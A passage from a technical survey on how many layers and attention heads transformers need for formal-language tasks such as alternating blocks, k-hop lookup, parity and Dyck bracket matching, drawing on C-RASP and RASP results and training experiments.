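| number of b's so far | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| an a with a b before it? | F, F, F, F | F, F, T, F |
| how many such a's | 0 | 1 |
| accepted? | yes | no |

No depth-1 formula can separate these two strings. Such a formula depends only on the last symbol and on how many a's and b's the string contains, and both strings have two a's, two b's and a final b.

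### From nesting depth to layers

Yang and colleagues proved that a formula of depth $k$ can define a language, meaning a set of strings, exactly when a transformer with $k$ layers can recognise it from inputs that start with a BOS token. The theorem covers a specific class of transformers:

- They are decoders without position encodings.
- They store every number with a fixed number of bits, except for the sums inside attention. A head divides one sum over positions by another, and only the terms of the sums and the final quotient are rounded.
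- Their feed-forward networks can compute any function of these finite-precision vectors.
- The same weights have to work for inputs of every length.

Sums are exempt from rounding because attention weights shrink as the input grows. If the model rounded every step, all the weights would round to zero beyond some input length.

To turn a formula into a transformer, we use one layer for each level of nesting. Suppose the formula checks whether there are at least as many a's as b's. An attention head attends evenly to all positions so far and averages a sequence with 1 at each a, −1 at each b and 0 at the BOS token. In a long string this average can be tiny, but the model always rounds down, so a negative average becomes at least one rounding step below zero. The feed-forward network then only has to check the sign. If the formula compares the counts with a constant, the BOS token contributes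 that constant to the average.

The other direction works because each entry of a vector has only finitely many possible values, so formulas can describe the entry's bits. Attention divides one sum by another. For each possible query vector, we can write both sums as weighted counts, then compute the bits of the quotient by long division, using comparisons between those counts. Each layer adds one level of nesting to the formulas.

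The transformers in this proof have one attention pattern per layer, but the same translation would work with more heads, because extra heads would only add counts at the same level. In this class of transformers, neither more heads nor more width can replace a missing layer.

The details of rounding and of the language both matter. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the weaker counting language that results from rounding the sums as well. Its formulas can compare counts with fixed numbers but cannot check whether there are more a's than b's. An older temporal logic, used for statements about sequences, can define the same sets of strings, but it needs depth 1,000 for the string of exactly 1,000 a's. The counting language needs only depth 1, and in experiments one layer is enough. A program's depth is therefore a good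 guide to the number of layers only if each level of nesting in the language corresponds to one layer in the model.

### Why each extra block needs another layer

The proof uses $L_k$, the set of strings made of $k$ alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For example, `aabb` is in $L_2$ and `aabba` is in $L_3$. Yang and colleagues proved that a formula of depth $k$ can define $L_k$ but, for $k$ of at least 2, no formula of depth $k-1$ can.

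The comparison of `aabb` with `abab` proves this for $L_2$. For $L_3$, suppose that some depth-2 formula did define it. We can derive a contradiction as follows:

1. Draw each string as a path on a grid, moving one step right for each a and one step up for each b. After $x$ a's and $y$ b's, the path is at the point $(x, y)$.
2. Each comparison inside an outer count, such as $2\,\#[Q_a] \le 3\,\#[Q_b]$, is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. The formula has finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a rectangle that no line crosses. We can choose one that touches the top edge of the grid.
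3. Fix the start of the string, so that the path reaches the rectangle's bottom left corner through a block of a's and then a block of b's. Fix the end too. The path leaves from the top right corner, where it has used up all its b's, so only a's can follow.
4. Inside the rectangle, the inner comparisons never change their values. The outer counts therefore depend on how many a's and b's the middle of the string contains, but not on their order.
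5. Fill the middle with b's and then a's, and the whole string has three blocks. Fill it with the same number of a's and then b's, and it has five. The formula gives both strings the same answer, so it does not define $L_3$.

With the start `aab` and the end `a`, for instance, the middle `ba` gives `aabbaa` and the middle `ab` gives `aababa`.

For deeper formulas, the same argument removes one level of nesting at a time. Once the innermost comparisons are constant in the middle of the string, Yang and colleagues replace them with fixed labels that depend only on the position and the total number of each symbol. Each round adds a block to the fixed start of the string. When only a depth-1 formula remains, swapping the order of symbols in the middle changes the number of blocks without changing the formula's answer.

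A rectangle that avoids all the lines may exist only for very long strings. If strings have a maximum length, depth 2 is enough for any task on strings of a's and b's. The condition

$$\#\big[\#[Q_a] = x \ \wedge\ \#[Q_b] = y\big] \ge 1$$

is true exactly when the path has passed through the point $(x, y)$, and the set of points on a path determines the string. For strings of up to 400 symbols there are about 80,000 points, so the formula would be enormous, but a wide enough two-layer transformer could evaluate it. The theorem rules out a single shallow model that works at every length. It does not rule out a shallow model for the lengths in an experiment.

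The number of layers needed also depends on which directions the model can read in. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for formulas that can count later positions as well as earlier ones. Each level of nesting in these formulas handles two more blocks instead of one, so five blocks need depth 3 instead of depth 5. An encoder can also read in both directions, but they proved the exact match between formulas and transformers only for decoders. They used a different family of languages to prove that extra layers add power to decoders with several common position encodings.

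### Training on alternating blocks

Training a model to recognise $L_k$ requires examples of strings outside $L_k$, and the choice of those examples could affect what the model learns. Yang and colleagues avoided having to choose them by training on a next-token task. Every input belongs to $L_k$, and at each position the model predicts which symbols could come next, including the end of the string. In practice, it outputs 1 if the string so far has all $k$ blocks, and 0 otherwise.

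This version needs two fewer layers than recognition. For $L_3$, the depth-1 formula $Q_a \wedge \#[Q_b] \ge 1$ is enough, because an `a` after a `b` must be in the third block. For $L_4$, the last output should be 0 for the prefix `aabb`, which has two blocks, and 1 for `abab`, which has four. A one-layer decoder without position encodings must give both the same output, whatever its width, precision or number of heads. In general, depth $k$ is enough for $k+2$ blocks but not for $k+3$.

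Yang and colleagues trained models with 1 to 10 layers on each task from 3 to 12 blocks. For each task, they used 800 strings for training and 200 for validation, with the boundaries between blocks at random positions. The test strings had up to 400 symbols, compared with 201 to 250 in training, and every position had to be right. These are the accuracies around the predicted depth, in percent:

| Blocks | Predicted layers | One layer fewer | Predicted number | One layer more |
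|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 51 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 4 | 37 | 100 | 98 |
| 7 | 5 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 6 | 75 | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 7 | 66 | 95 | 99 |
| 10 | 8 | 77 | 96 | 96 |
| 11 | 9 | 31 | 96 | 89 |
| 12 | 10 | 27 | 62 | – |

For tasks with up to 11 blocks, models of the predicted depth got at least 95% of strings completely right, while models with one layer fewer never got above 77%. This is much stronger evidence for a depth limit than the 2021 comparisons, because the limit rises by one layer with each block added to the task. A general difficulty in training shallow models would not produce that pattern.

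The prediction fits the results less closely for tasks with more blocks. With eight blocks, five layers were enough to get 75% of strings right, although six are needed in theory. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model with too few layers has to fail only on some strings, and random block boundaries may seldom produce the hardest ones. With 11 blocks, accuracy fell from 46% at seven layers to 31% at eight, then jumped to 96% at nine.

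The 62% for 12 blocks is a different kind of failure, because a ten-layer solution exists. Yang and colleagues suggest that width, the variety of the data and the training dynamics of deep models may play a role. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues that when models in such experiments have enough depth, width and precision, any shortfall must come from learning. It proposes that such failures occur because a learner may need to train on impractically long strings before it can find a solution that works at every length.

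A task can be hard for transformers to learn even when a depth-1 formula expresses it. One example is parity restricted to strings with at most $k$ a's, which a depth-1 formula can express by listing the allowed counts 0, 2, 4 and so on. Zetzsche and colleagues report that transformers trained on this task fail to generalise to longer inputs even at $k = 50$. They prove an upper bound on the number of training strings needed, which is exponential in $k$ for this task but only polynomial for checking whether a string has at least $k$ a's. Trained models generalised much better on the second task. Formula size may therefore matter for training even when the depth is only 1.

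### Depth bounds for lookup and composition

Counting blocks needs one more layer for each block, but some tasks that look just as sequential need far fewer layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a lookup task called $k$-hop in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. Each hop goes from the current token to its last earlier occurrence, then to the token right after that occurrence. In `baebcabebdea`, the first hop goes from the final a to the b after the previous a. The second hop goes from that b to the c after the previous b, so the answer for two hops is c.

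A program that makes one hop at a time has a depth that grows in proportion to $k$. Sanford and colleagues found a shorter one by doubling. Once every position has found where one hop leads, it can fetch the result of the position it has reached, which gives two hops. Repeating this gives four hops, then eight. Their construction needs only

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers with one head each, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 16 hops, this gives six layers.

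Sanford and colleagues also trained decoders with two to six layers on up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 tokens from an alphabet of four. Six layers did well up to 16 hops, five up to 8 and four up to 4. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn, as the construction predicts. The formula would allow five layers to reach 15 hops and four to reach 7, so these rounded figures support the doubling better than the exact formula. However, a closer analysis by Sanford and colleagues placed the threshold at the formula's value.

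The matching lower bound depends on a conjecture about distributed computing, in which many machines with small memories exchange messages in rounds. The conjecture says that the number of rounds these machines need to tell one cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes each is at least proportional to $\log N$. Sanford and colleagues showed that the machines can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, so if the conjecture holds, $k$-hop needs a depth at least proportional to $\log k$. The bound applies only when $k$ grows with the input length and the model's width times its number of heads is somewhat smaller than $k$. The trained models must have been much wider than 16, so the bound does not explain where their limits fell.

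*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved a lower bound for decoders without relying on any conjecture. An earlier paper, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), had shown that a single layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is large compared with the layer's parameters. Chen and colleagues extended this to any fixed number of layers. Their input contains $L$ functions as lookup tables, and the model has to apply one function to a starting value, the next to the result, and so on. At each step after the first, the table entry also depends on an additional query value.

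The tables appear in reverse order, with the function that the model applies last at the beginning of the input. In a decoder, the positions that hold this table cannot attend to anything that would show which entry matters. An $(L+1)$-layer decoder can solve the task with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length. An $L$-layer decoder fails whenever

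$$H \cdot d \cdot p \ \le\ n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the width of each head and $p$ the number of bits per number.

The exponent is so small that the bound does not apply at ordinary input lengths. For one layer, the exponent is 1/16, and a one-head model at the 2021 width has $Hdp = 6{,}144$, so the bound applies only to inputs of more than about $10^{60}$ tokens. The theorem shows that extra layers can enormously reduce the width needed for long enough inputs, but it cannot be used to predict where a trained model will fail.

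The three depth results differ in what they assume:

| | Task | Layers that are enough | Lower bound | Depends on a conjecture? | May parameters depend on input length? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | recognising $k$ alternating blocks | $k$ | $k-1$ layers fail | no | no |
| Sanford and colleagues | $k$-hop lookup | $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ | at least proportional to $\log k$ | yes | yes |
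| Chen and colleagues | composing $L$ functions | $L+1$ | $L$ layers fail unless the model is large | no | yes |

Letting parameters depend on the input length makes a lower bound stronger, because the bound then rules out even models built for one particular length, but it makes an upper bound weaker, because each length may need a different model. Yang and colleagues' result is therefore the most relevant to whether a model trained on short strings will also work on long ones.

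None of these results settles how many layers the 2021 encoders needed. Chen and colleagues' proof relies on decoders being unable to read ahead, and an encoder can compose $L$ functions using a number of layers proportional to only $\log L$. They also show that a similar bound for encoders with several layers would imply a breakthrough on long-standing open problems about circuits.

### Lower bounds on heads

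The C-RASP theorem gives no minimum number of heads. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) instead relate program size to width, showing that a C-RASP program with $m$ variables fits into a single-head transformer of width $2m$ plus a constant. They note that this is only an upper bound, because storing the variables more compactly might need less width.

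Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that $k$ heads in a single layer without a feed-forward network can compute the parity of $k$ bits but not of $k+1$, whatever the model's width or precision.

The case of one head and two bits shows the idea. The head's output is a fraction with a positive denominator, so its sign depends only on the numerator. Each position contributes its own term to the numerator, which therefore has the form $f(x_1, x_2) = c + u(x_1) + v(x_2)$, and it follows that

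$$f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0).$$

If a negative value means odd parity, both terms on the right must be negative and neither term on the left can be, so the two sides cannot be equal.

With $k$ heads, the output is a sum of $k$ fractions. Multiplying it by all the denominators gives a sum of products, each involving at most $k$ of the $k+1$ bits. We then add up these sums over all inputs, with a plus sign for even parity and a minus sign for odd parity. Every product cancels, because flipping a bit it does not involve changes its sign in the total but not its value. The total is therefore zero, but it would be positive if the model computed parity.

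The same argument shows that $k$-hop lookup needs at least $k$ heads in such a layer. Sixteen hops therefore need at least 16 heads in one layer, whereas Sanford and colleagues' construction uses six layers of one head each, although their model also allows arbitrary elementwise functions. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that almost all true/false functions of $n$ bits need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads in a single layer, and that $2^n$ heads are always enough.

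Adding a feed-forward network removes the exact limit, because one head can average the bits and a large enough network can compute the parity from that average. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) shows that if one layer is followed by a rational function (a ratio of two polynomials), the number of heads times the function's degree must grow at least in proportion to the number of bits. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that no one-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length, however many heads it has, and constructs a four-layer transformer that does.

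*The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proved a lower bound for one layer that includes a feed-forward network. The tasks depend on $D$ separate minima or maxima over the input. For example, adding the largest and smallest numbers in a list has $D = 2$. With $D$ heads, each head can find one of these values, but with fewer, the head outputs become nearly the same for inputs that need different answers, and the feed-forward network has to separate them. If the weights are bounded and the width per head is fixed, the number of parameters must then grow exponentially with the input length.

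This bound limits the model's size, and a wide head can avoid it by storing the whole input. For a task with $D = 2$ and a single head of width 256, the width used in the 2021 experiments, the formula gives no restriction until the input has more than about 1,000 positions. It would therefore not restrict the models in those experiments, where inputs had at most 100 positions.

Yu and colleagues also tested the prediction in training. Their models took sequences of 8 to 128 vectors and had to add four maxima, each taken over a different combination of the input's coordinates. With one to three heads, the error grew as the sequences got longer. With four heads, it fell to about one millionth of the answers' variance, and a fifth head was not necessary. They kept the best result across several seeds, which makes this a fair test of whether fewer heads could have worked.

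*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (2025) gives a similar bound for a task in which each output depends on $q$ chosen input tokens. One version requires at least $q$ heads at any width, but only if attention scores cannot combine a token's content with its position.

These proofs do not apply to the 2021 head counts. In the histogram task without BOS, one head with an ordinary feed-forward network is enough, although the program uses two heads. For the double histogram, no known theorem shows that an ordinary two-layer model needs a second head in either layer. Chen and colleagues' bound for several layers depends on the number of heads only through its product with width and precision, so wider heads can make up for having fewer of them.

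Yu and colleagues conjecture that a model with several layers needs at least $D$ heads in total, so $L \cdot h \geq D$ for $h$ heads per layer. Accuracy changed at that point in their two-layer experiments. If the conjecture holds, two layers with two heads each could replace one layer with four on these tasks. The compiled size $(L, H)$ would then be a poor guide to the minimum number of heads per layer, because a program that computes all $D$ values in its first layer has $H = D$ even if a model could spread that computation over several layers.

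## Bracket matching: how the task format changes the number of layers

For Dyck-1 prefix labelling, C-RASP gives a lower bound that matches the 2021 program, which has two layers. No one-layer decoder without position encodings can do this task, because the model has to label broken strings as well as legal ones. If it sees only legal strings, one layer is enough.

### Why labelling takes two layers

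The Dyck-1 program computes the balance in its first layer and checks in its second whether the balance has ever been negative. Yang and colleagues express the same two steps as a C-RASP formula for balanced strings:

$$\#[Q_{(}] = \#[Q_{)}] \ \wedge\ \#\big[\#[Q_{(}] < \#[Q_{)}]\big] = 0$$

The first condition requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The second requires that no prefix has more closing than opening brackets. The formula checks this by counting such prefixes, which puts one count inside another and gives the formula depth 2. These two conditions are enough to determine the three labels. The label is F if any such prefix exists, and otherwise T if the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and P if they are not.

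Two strings of four brackets show that depth 1 is too little:

| | `()()` | `)(()` |
|---|---|---|
| balance | 1, 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1, 0 |
| opening and closing brackets | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| last symbol | `)` | `)` |
| negative prefixes so far | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| correct final label | T | F |

A depth-1 formula or a one-layer decoder without position encodings can use only the last symbol and the counts, so either would give both strings the same final label. For this class of models, the program's two layers are necessary and sufficient.

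The figure of two layers depends on counting nested steps rather than every operation in the program. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who use Dyck-1 as an example when estimating how many training strings a transformer needs, assume at least seven layers, one for each operation in their program. But only the counting operations add depth, and no chain of them is longer than two.

### How a one-layer model can score 96.9%

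The one-layer Dyck-1 models of 2021 averaged 96.9% token accuracy. A model can score that high by labelling each prefix from its current balance alone, with F for negative, T for zero and P for positive. This rule fails only where the balance has been negative and has since returned to zero or above, as at the last three positions of `)(()`.

How often that happens depends on how the test strings are drawn. If every symbol were equally likely to be an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the neutral symbol, about 83% of the labels in strings of 100 symbols would be F, and the balance would have recovered at a large share of those positions. The balance-only rule would get about 37% of all labels wrong.

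Weiss and colleagues favoured legal prefixes so that the labels would not be mostly F, which also made the second check matter less. They do not say how strong this bias was, but a moderate one could explain the score. If a tenth of all labels were F, and the balance had recovered at a third of those positions, the rule would mislabel 3.3% of tokens and score 96.7%.

The effect of removing a layer also looks larger when measured by error rate. On average, the two-layer models got 0.7% of tokens wrong and the one-layer models got 3.1% wrong, more than four times as many. A more direct test would score the models only at positions where the balance has recovered, because the balance-only rule gets all of those wrong and the two-layer program gets them all right.

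The lower bound does not strictly apply to these models, which were encoders with position encodings. Position encodings let a single head look up the first symbol of the string, which is enough to distinguish `()()` from `)(()`. A head could also detect some later violations by weighting positions differently. A one-layer solution may also exist for the strings tested, since none had more than 100 symbols. The proof identifies a step that a one-layer model has no general way to perform. This plausibly explains the errors, but it doesn't show that every one-layer model of the 2021 kind had to make them.

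### One layer for legal strings

Suppose instead that the model sees only legal strings and predicts, at each position, which symbols may come next. An opening bracket is always possible. A closing bracket is possible if the balance is positive, and the string may end if the balance is zero. The balance can't have been negative earlier, so there is nothing for the second check to find. A depth-1 formula that compares the two counts is enough:

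| Format | Strings the model sees | What it must work out | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognition | any | is the balance zero, and was it ever negative? | 2 |
| prefix labelling | any | the sign of the balance, and was it ever negative? | 2 |
| next symbols | legal only | is the balance positive or zero? | 1 |

The same change of format saved two layers in the task of counting alternating blocks.

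Researchers often choose this format because most random illegal strings are so easy to reject that a model learns little about recognition from them. Huang and colleagues tried a published method that makes harder examples by altering legal strings, but in preliminary experiments their models still learned shortcuts on bracket languages, so the team trained only on legal strings. For Dyck-1, this choice also means the task needs one fewer layer.

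Their bracket languages have one bracket type and a maximum nesting depth. If the maximum is four, an opening bracket can come next only while the balance is below four. One layer can check this too, and the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a trained one-layer model does so in four lines. One head attends evenly to all tokens so far and computes the shares that are BOS, opening brackets and closing brackets. The feed-forward network compares these shares, and the last two lines turn the result into predictions.

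BOS occurs exactly once, so its share serves as the unit of measurement. An opening bracket is allowed if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of BOS:

| Legal prefix after BOS | BOS | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | `(` or end |
| `((((` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | `)` |
| `(((()` | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | `(` or `)` |
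| `(((())))` | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | `(` or end |

After `((((`, the difference is 4/5, exactly four times the share of BOS, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

Huang and colleagues trained models for four maximum depths on strings of up to 50 symbols. They counted a string as correct only if the model was right about every possible next symbol at every position:

| Maximum depth | Layers, heads per layer and width | Accuracy at 101–150 symbols | Extracted program |
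|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1, 16 | 100% | one head, unequal weights |
| 3 | 1, 1, 16 | 100% | none |
| 4 | 1, 2, 256 | 98.3% | one head, equal weights |
| 12 | 4, 2, 256 | 97.4% | two heads, both in the first layer |

At depth two, the head gives opening and closing brackets different weights, which distorts the shares it returns. The feed-forward network can allow for this distortion, and the program combines its output with information about the current symbol. Wen and colleagues had found similarly unbalanced attention in bracket models and warned that it could cause errors on very long strings. This model made no errors on strings of up to 150 symbols.

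The depth-twelve model shows why the size of a trained model is an unreliable measure of the size of its task. It has four layers, but the extracted program uses only the first. One head in that layer collects equal shares, as in the depth-four program. The other attends mainly to BOS but also gathers information about the brackets, and it corrects some of the errors that the first head's result would cause. The program's output matched the full model's on 99% of test strings.

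Huang and colleagues could not extract a program from the depth-three model because its behaviour changed when they replaced its normalisation step with a linear one. The model's accuracy still shows that one layer with one head is enough at these lengths.

Limiting the nesting depth does not reduce the number of layers needed for recognition. The strings `()()` and `)(()` never nest more than one level deep, so a model that also has to reject illegal strings still needs two layers. Two are enough because the second layer can check for a negative balance and a balance above the maximum at the same time. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* uses recognition of the depth-four language as an example of a C-RASP program.

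### Matching brackets of two types

In Dyck-2, the program must also find the opening bracket that each closing bracket closes. In RASP as Weiss and colleagues define it, the program takes three layers to compute the balance, number the brackets at each level, and look up the partner. With `select_best`, the program chooses the partner by position index instead. The index is an input, so the lookup needs only the levels to be computed first and can happen in the second layer.

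Prefix labelling needs one more layer after the lookup. In `[)()`, the last bracket matches its partner and the balance is zero, but the string broke at the second symbol. Only a check over all earlier positions can find that. In the next-symbol format, this check again has nothing to find. Each position just looks up the innermost open bracket, which is the last opening bracket whose level equals the current balance. By the counting rules, the number of layers is:

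| Format | RASP as defined | With `select_best` |
|---|---|---|
| prefix labelling, any string | 4 | 3 |
| next symbols, legal strings only | 3 | 2 |

The missing history check may also be why the two-layer Dyck-2 models still reached 98.8% in 2021. They could have matched most brackets correctly and made mistakes mainly where a broken string later looked legal.

### Earlier constructions and trained models

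Results on transformers and brackets can seem contradictory, often because the studies use different task formats, languages or kinds of attention. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise Dyck-2 at every length. A hard-attention head reads only from the position with the highest score, so it cannot count by averaging, as the RASP programs do.

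Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a hard-attention network can recognise bracket strings with a maximum nesting depth of $D$ using $D + 1$ layers, or five layers for a depth of four. Because the network doesn't count, it has to work from the inside out, pairing off the innermost remaining brackets in each layer and checking at the end that none are left over.

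Yao and colleagues needed only two layers for any maximum nesting depth when they used ordinary softmax attention and the next-symbol format, which they call generation. A theorem in their appendix extends the two-layer construction to Dyck-2 with unlimited nesting, for generation only, although Weiss and colleagues describe the earlier constructions as leaving that case open.

The first layer averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, which gives the balance divided by the number of symbols so far. A head in the second layer attends to the innermost open bracket. Its score for each position includes a large term for the right depth, a smaller one for an opening bracket and a still smaller one for a later position. This is `select_best` written as an attention score, which supports Weiss and colleagues' decision to base their Dyck-2 prediction on it.

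The construction by Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, recognises the looser language in which `([)]` counts as balanced. It keeps a separate balance for each bracket type, using two vector entries per type, and never has to match a closing bracket with its partner. The three constructions that use averaging compare as follows:

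| Construction | Language | Format | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | two types, may interleave | recognition | 2 | 3 in total |
| Yao and colleagues | any number of types, properly nested | next symbols | 2 | 4 in the first layer |
| Weiss and colleagues, with `select_best` | any number of types, properly nested | prefix labelling | 3 | 1 per layer |

The head counts are less comparable than the layer counts. One of the four heads in Yao and colleagues' first layer only copies each position's own information. RASP leaves out this head because earlier results remain available.

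Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained models in the next-symbol format. On the two-type interleaving language, the models with absolute position encodings were 100% accurate at the shortest test lengths, but their accuracy fell to 85.2% and then 63.3% on longer strings. The researchers' construction works up to a length that grows exponentially with the number of bits of precision, so a solution that stays accurate on longer strings exists.

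Properly nested brackets were harder still. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained encoders in which each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions. On long Dyck-2 strings, models with a start symbol reached 58.82% accuracy, while those without one failed completely. In the models with a start symbol, second-layer attention behaved like a stack, selecting the bracket that had to close next, or the start symbol when no bracket was open. This resembles the lookup in the `select_best` program, although the low accuracy on long strings means these models had at best an imperfect version of it.

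### What C-RASP can express about Dyck-2

If nesting has a maximum depth, C-RASP can recognise brackets of several types. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) proves that a depth-3 program is enough for any fixed number of types and any fixed maximum. C-RASP cannot compare one position with another, so the program can't look up a bracket's partner. It counts brackets separately for each type and level:

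1. The first counts give the balance, and with it the level of every bracket.
2. The second counts record how many opening and closing brackets of each type have occurred at each level.
3. The third count checks whether a violation has occurred anywhere so far.

In `()[)`, all four brackets are at level 1. One round bracket opens at that level and two close, so the last one must be a mismatch. The program needs a separate count for each combination of bracket type and level, so its width grows with the maximum nesting depth, but the number of layers stays the same.

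In the next-symbol format, the third step is again unnecessary. At the current level, exactly one type has an unmatched opening bracket, and that type may close next. Two layers are therefore enough, as in Yao and colleagues' construction.

Depth 1 is not enough once brackets can nest three deep. The legal prefixes `([()` and `[(()` contain the same symbols and both end in `)`. `]` can come next in the first and `)` in the second, but a depth-1 formula can't distinguish them.

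If nesting has no limit, no number of layers is enough. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) proves that C-RASP cannot define Dyck-2, using strings of $n$ opening brackets followed by $n$ closing ones. Halfway through such a string, a formula with $c$ counts carries forward only the values of those counts. Each value lies between 0 and $n$, so there are at most $(n+1)^c$ combinations, but there are $2^n$ possible sequences of opening brackets. With 10 counts and 100 opening brackets, that is about $10^{20}$ combinations for $10^{30}$ sequences. Two different sequences must therefore produce the same counts, and the formula will accept the same closing brackets after both, although they need different ones.

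The next-symbol format has the same problem. If two sequences leave the formula in the same state, we can close brackets in both until their innermost open brackets have different types. Both strings are still legal, but the formula predicts the same next symbols for both, even though they need different closing brackets. Changing the format saves a layer for Dyck-1 because the model only has to track a single balance, but for Dyck-2 it has to track the type of every open bracket in either format.

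Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that fixed-precision decoders without position encodings cannot handle Dyck-2 at every length, however many layers they have. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* also proves that they can handle the looser language in which brackets of different types may interleave, so the difficulty comes from the nesting rather than the number of bracket types.

This does not contradict the three- and four-layer RASP programs, because those programs compare levels and indices between positions with as much precision as they need. Yao and colleagues' two-layer construction also uses position vectors. It divides each balance by the number of symbols so far, so neighbouring balances become harder to distinguish as strings grow. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* shows that a richer logic, first-order logic with majority quantifiers, can define Dyck-2. That logic can describe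 every transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, but it may also define languages that no such transformer can recognise, so the result does not show whether these transformers can recognise Dyck-2.

The impossibility result matters little at the string lengths used in the 2021 experiment. Strings of up to 100 symbols cannot nest more than 100 levels deep, so a C-RASP program that handles 100 levels covers every string in the experiment, including prefixes with unclosed brackets. This program has depth 3, the same number of layers as the `select_best` program, but it needs about 200 pairs of counts, one for each bracket type at each nesting level, while the `select_best` program needs one lookup.

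## Layer and head counts when training is confined to RASP-like operations

An ordinary transformer with the same number of layers and heads as a RASP program can solve the task differently from the program, because its heads aren't restricted to single comparisons and its vectors don't have to keep values separate. Friedman and colleagues imposed both restrictions in their Transformer Programs. Every attention head performs one select-aggregate step, so a trained model converts directly into Python code. The number of heads is therefore the number of such steps the learned program can use.

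### How a Transformer Program works

The vector at each position is divided into slots, each holding one named variable. The initial variables are the token and the position. Each head learns which variable to use as its query, which as its key and which as its value, and writes its result into a new slot. It also learns a matching rule that pairs each possible query value with one key value.

Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which letters and numbers alternate. The model has to output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before. For `a1b2b2a` the answer is 1:

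| | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 1:** previous token | – | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

In the second layer, the head at the final `a` attends to a position whose previous token was `a` and copies the token there. A model trained with just these two layers and one head in each was right on every test input.

Gradient descent cannot adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so during training each choice is a weighted mixture of the options. Lowering a "temperature" setting gradually shifts the weight onto one of them. At the end, the model keeps only the most likely option.

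Each head is either categorical or numerical. A categorical head copies a value from one matching position, using the nearest if several match and the BOS token if none do. A numerical head adds up the numbers at all matching positions. If those numbers are all 1, the sum is the number of matching positions, so one numerical head can compute `selector_width`.

These operations are narrower than RASP's in two ways that affect the count:

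- Each query value can match only one key value. No single head can select "all smaller tokens", as the sorting program does.
- Each MLP is a lookup table that reads two variables. An elementwise operation in RASP can read any number of them.

The output step is less restricted. A final classifier adds up weighted contributions from all the variables, so an answer can combine partial evidence from many of them.

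### The sizes of the best models

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on seven of the 2021 tasks, with at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others. All inputs started with a BOS token. The table compares their best models with the hand-written programs:

| Task | Program's compiled size $(L, H)$ | Trained model: layers, heads per layer | MLPs per layer | Token accuracy |
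|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | (2, 1) | 3, 8 | 2 | 99.79% |
| Histogram | (1, 1) | 1, 4 | 2 | 100% |
| Double histogram | (2, 2) | 3, 4 | 2 | 98.40% |
| Sort | (2, 1) | 3, 8 | 4 | 99.83% |
| Most frequent | (3, 2) | 3, 8 | 4 | 75.69% |
| Dyck-1 | (2, 1) | 3, 8 | 2 | 99.30% |
| Dyck-2 | (3, 1) with `select_best` | 3, 4 | 4 | 99.09% |

The trained models have at least four times as many heads in total as the programs use. For both reversal and sorting, the trained model has 24 heads and the program uses 2.

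Most of this gap comes from the search. According to the paper's appendix, the search covered models with two or three layers and four or eight heads per layer, the same sizes as the search over ordinary transformers, although the one-layer histogram model falls outside that range. The programs never need more than two heads in a layer, so the search included none of the compiled sizes. It also kept the most accurate model rather than the smallest accurate one. Half the heads in every model were categorical and half numerical, even when the task did not need both. The reversal program, for example, has nothing to count when the input ends with a marker.

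For sorting, a smaller model with two layers and four heads per layer exceeded 99% accuracy. Another, with three layers and two categorical heads per layer, reached 99.99%, slightly above the 24-head model in the table.

The two-layer sorting model's code, which is about 300 lines long and relies on various rules of thumb, suggests what the extra heads are for. One head looks for a 1 when it is near the start of the output and for a 4 when it is further along. If it finds a 1, the classifier becomes more likely to write 1 at the first or second position. Such a head supplies evidence about the answer, whereas each head in the hand-written program performs a step that the next one needs. On strings of at most eight tokens, combining enough of this evidence can produce nearly perfect sorting.

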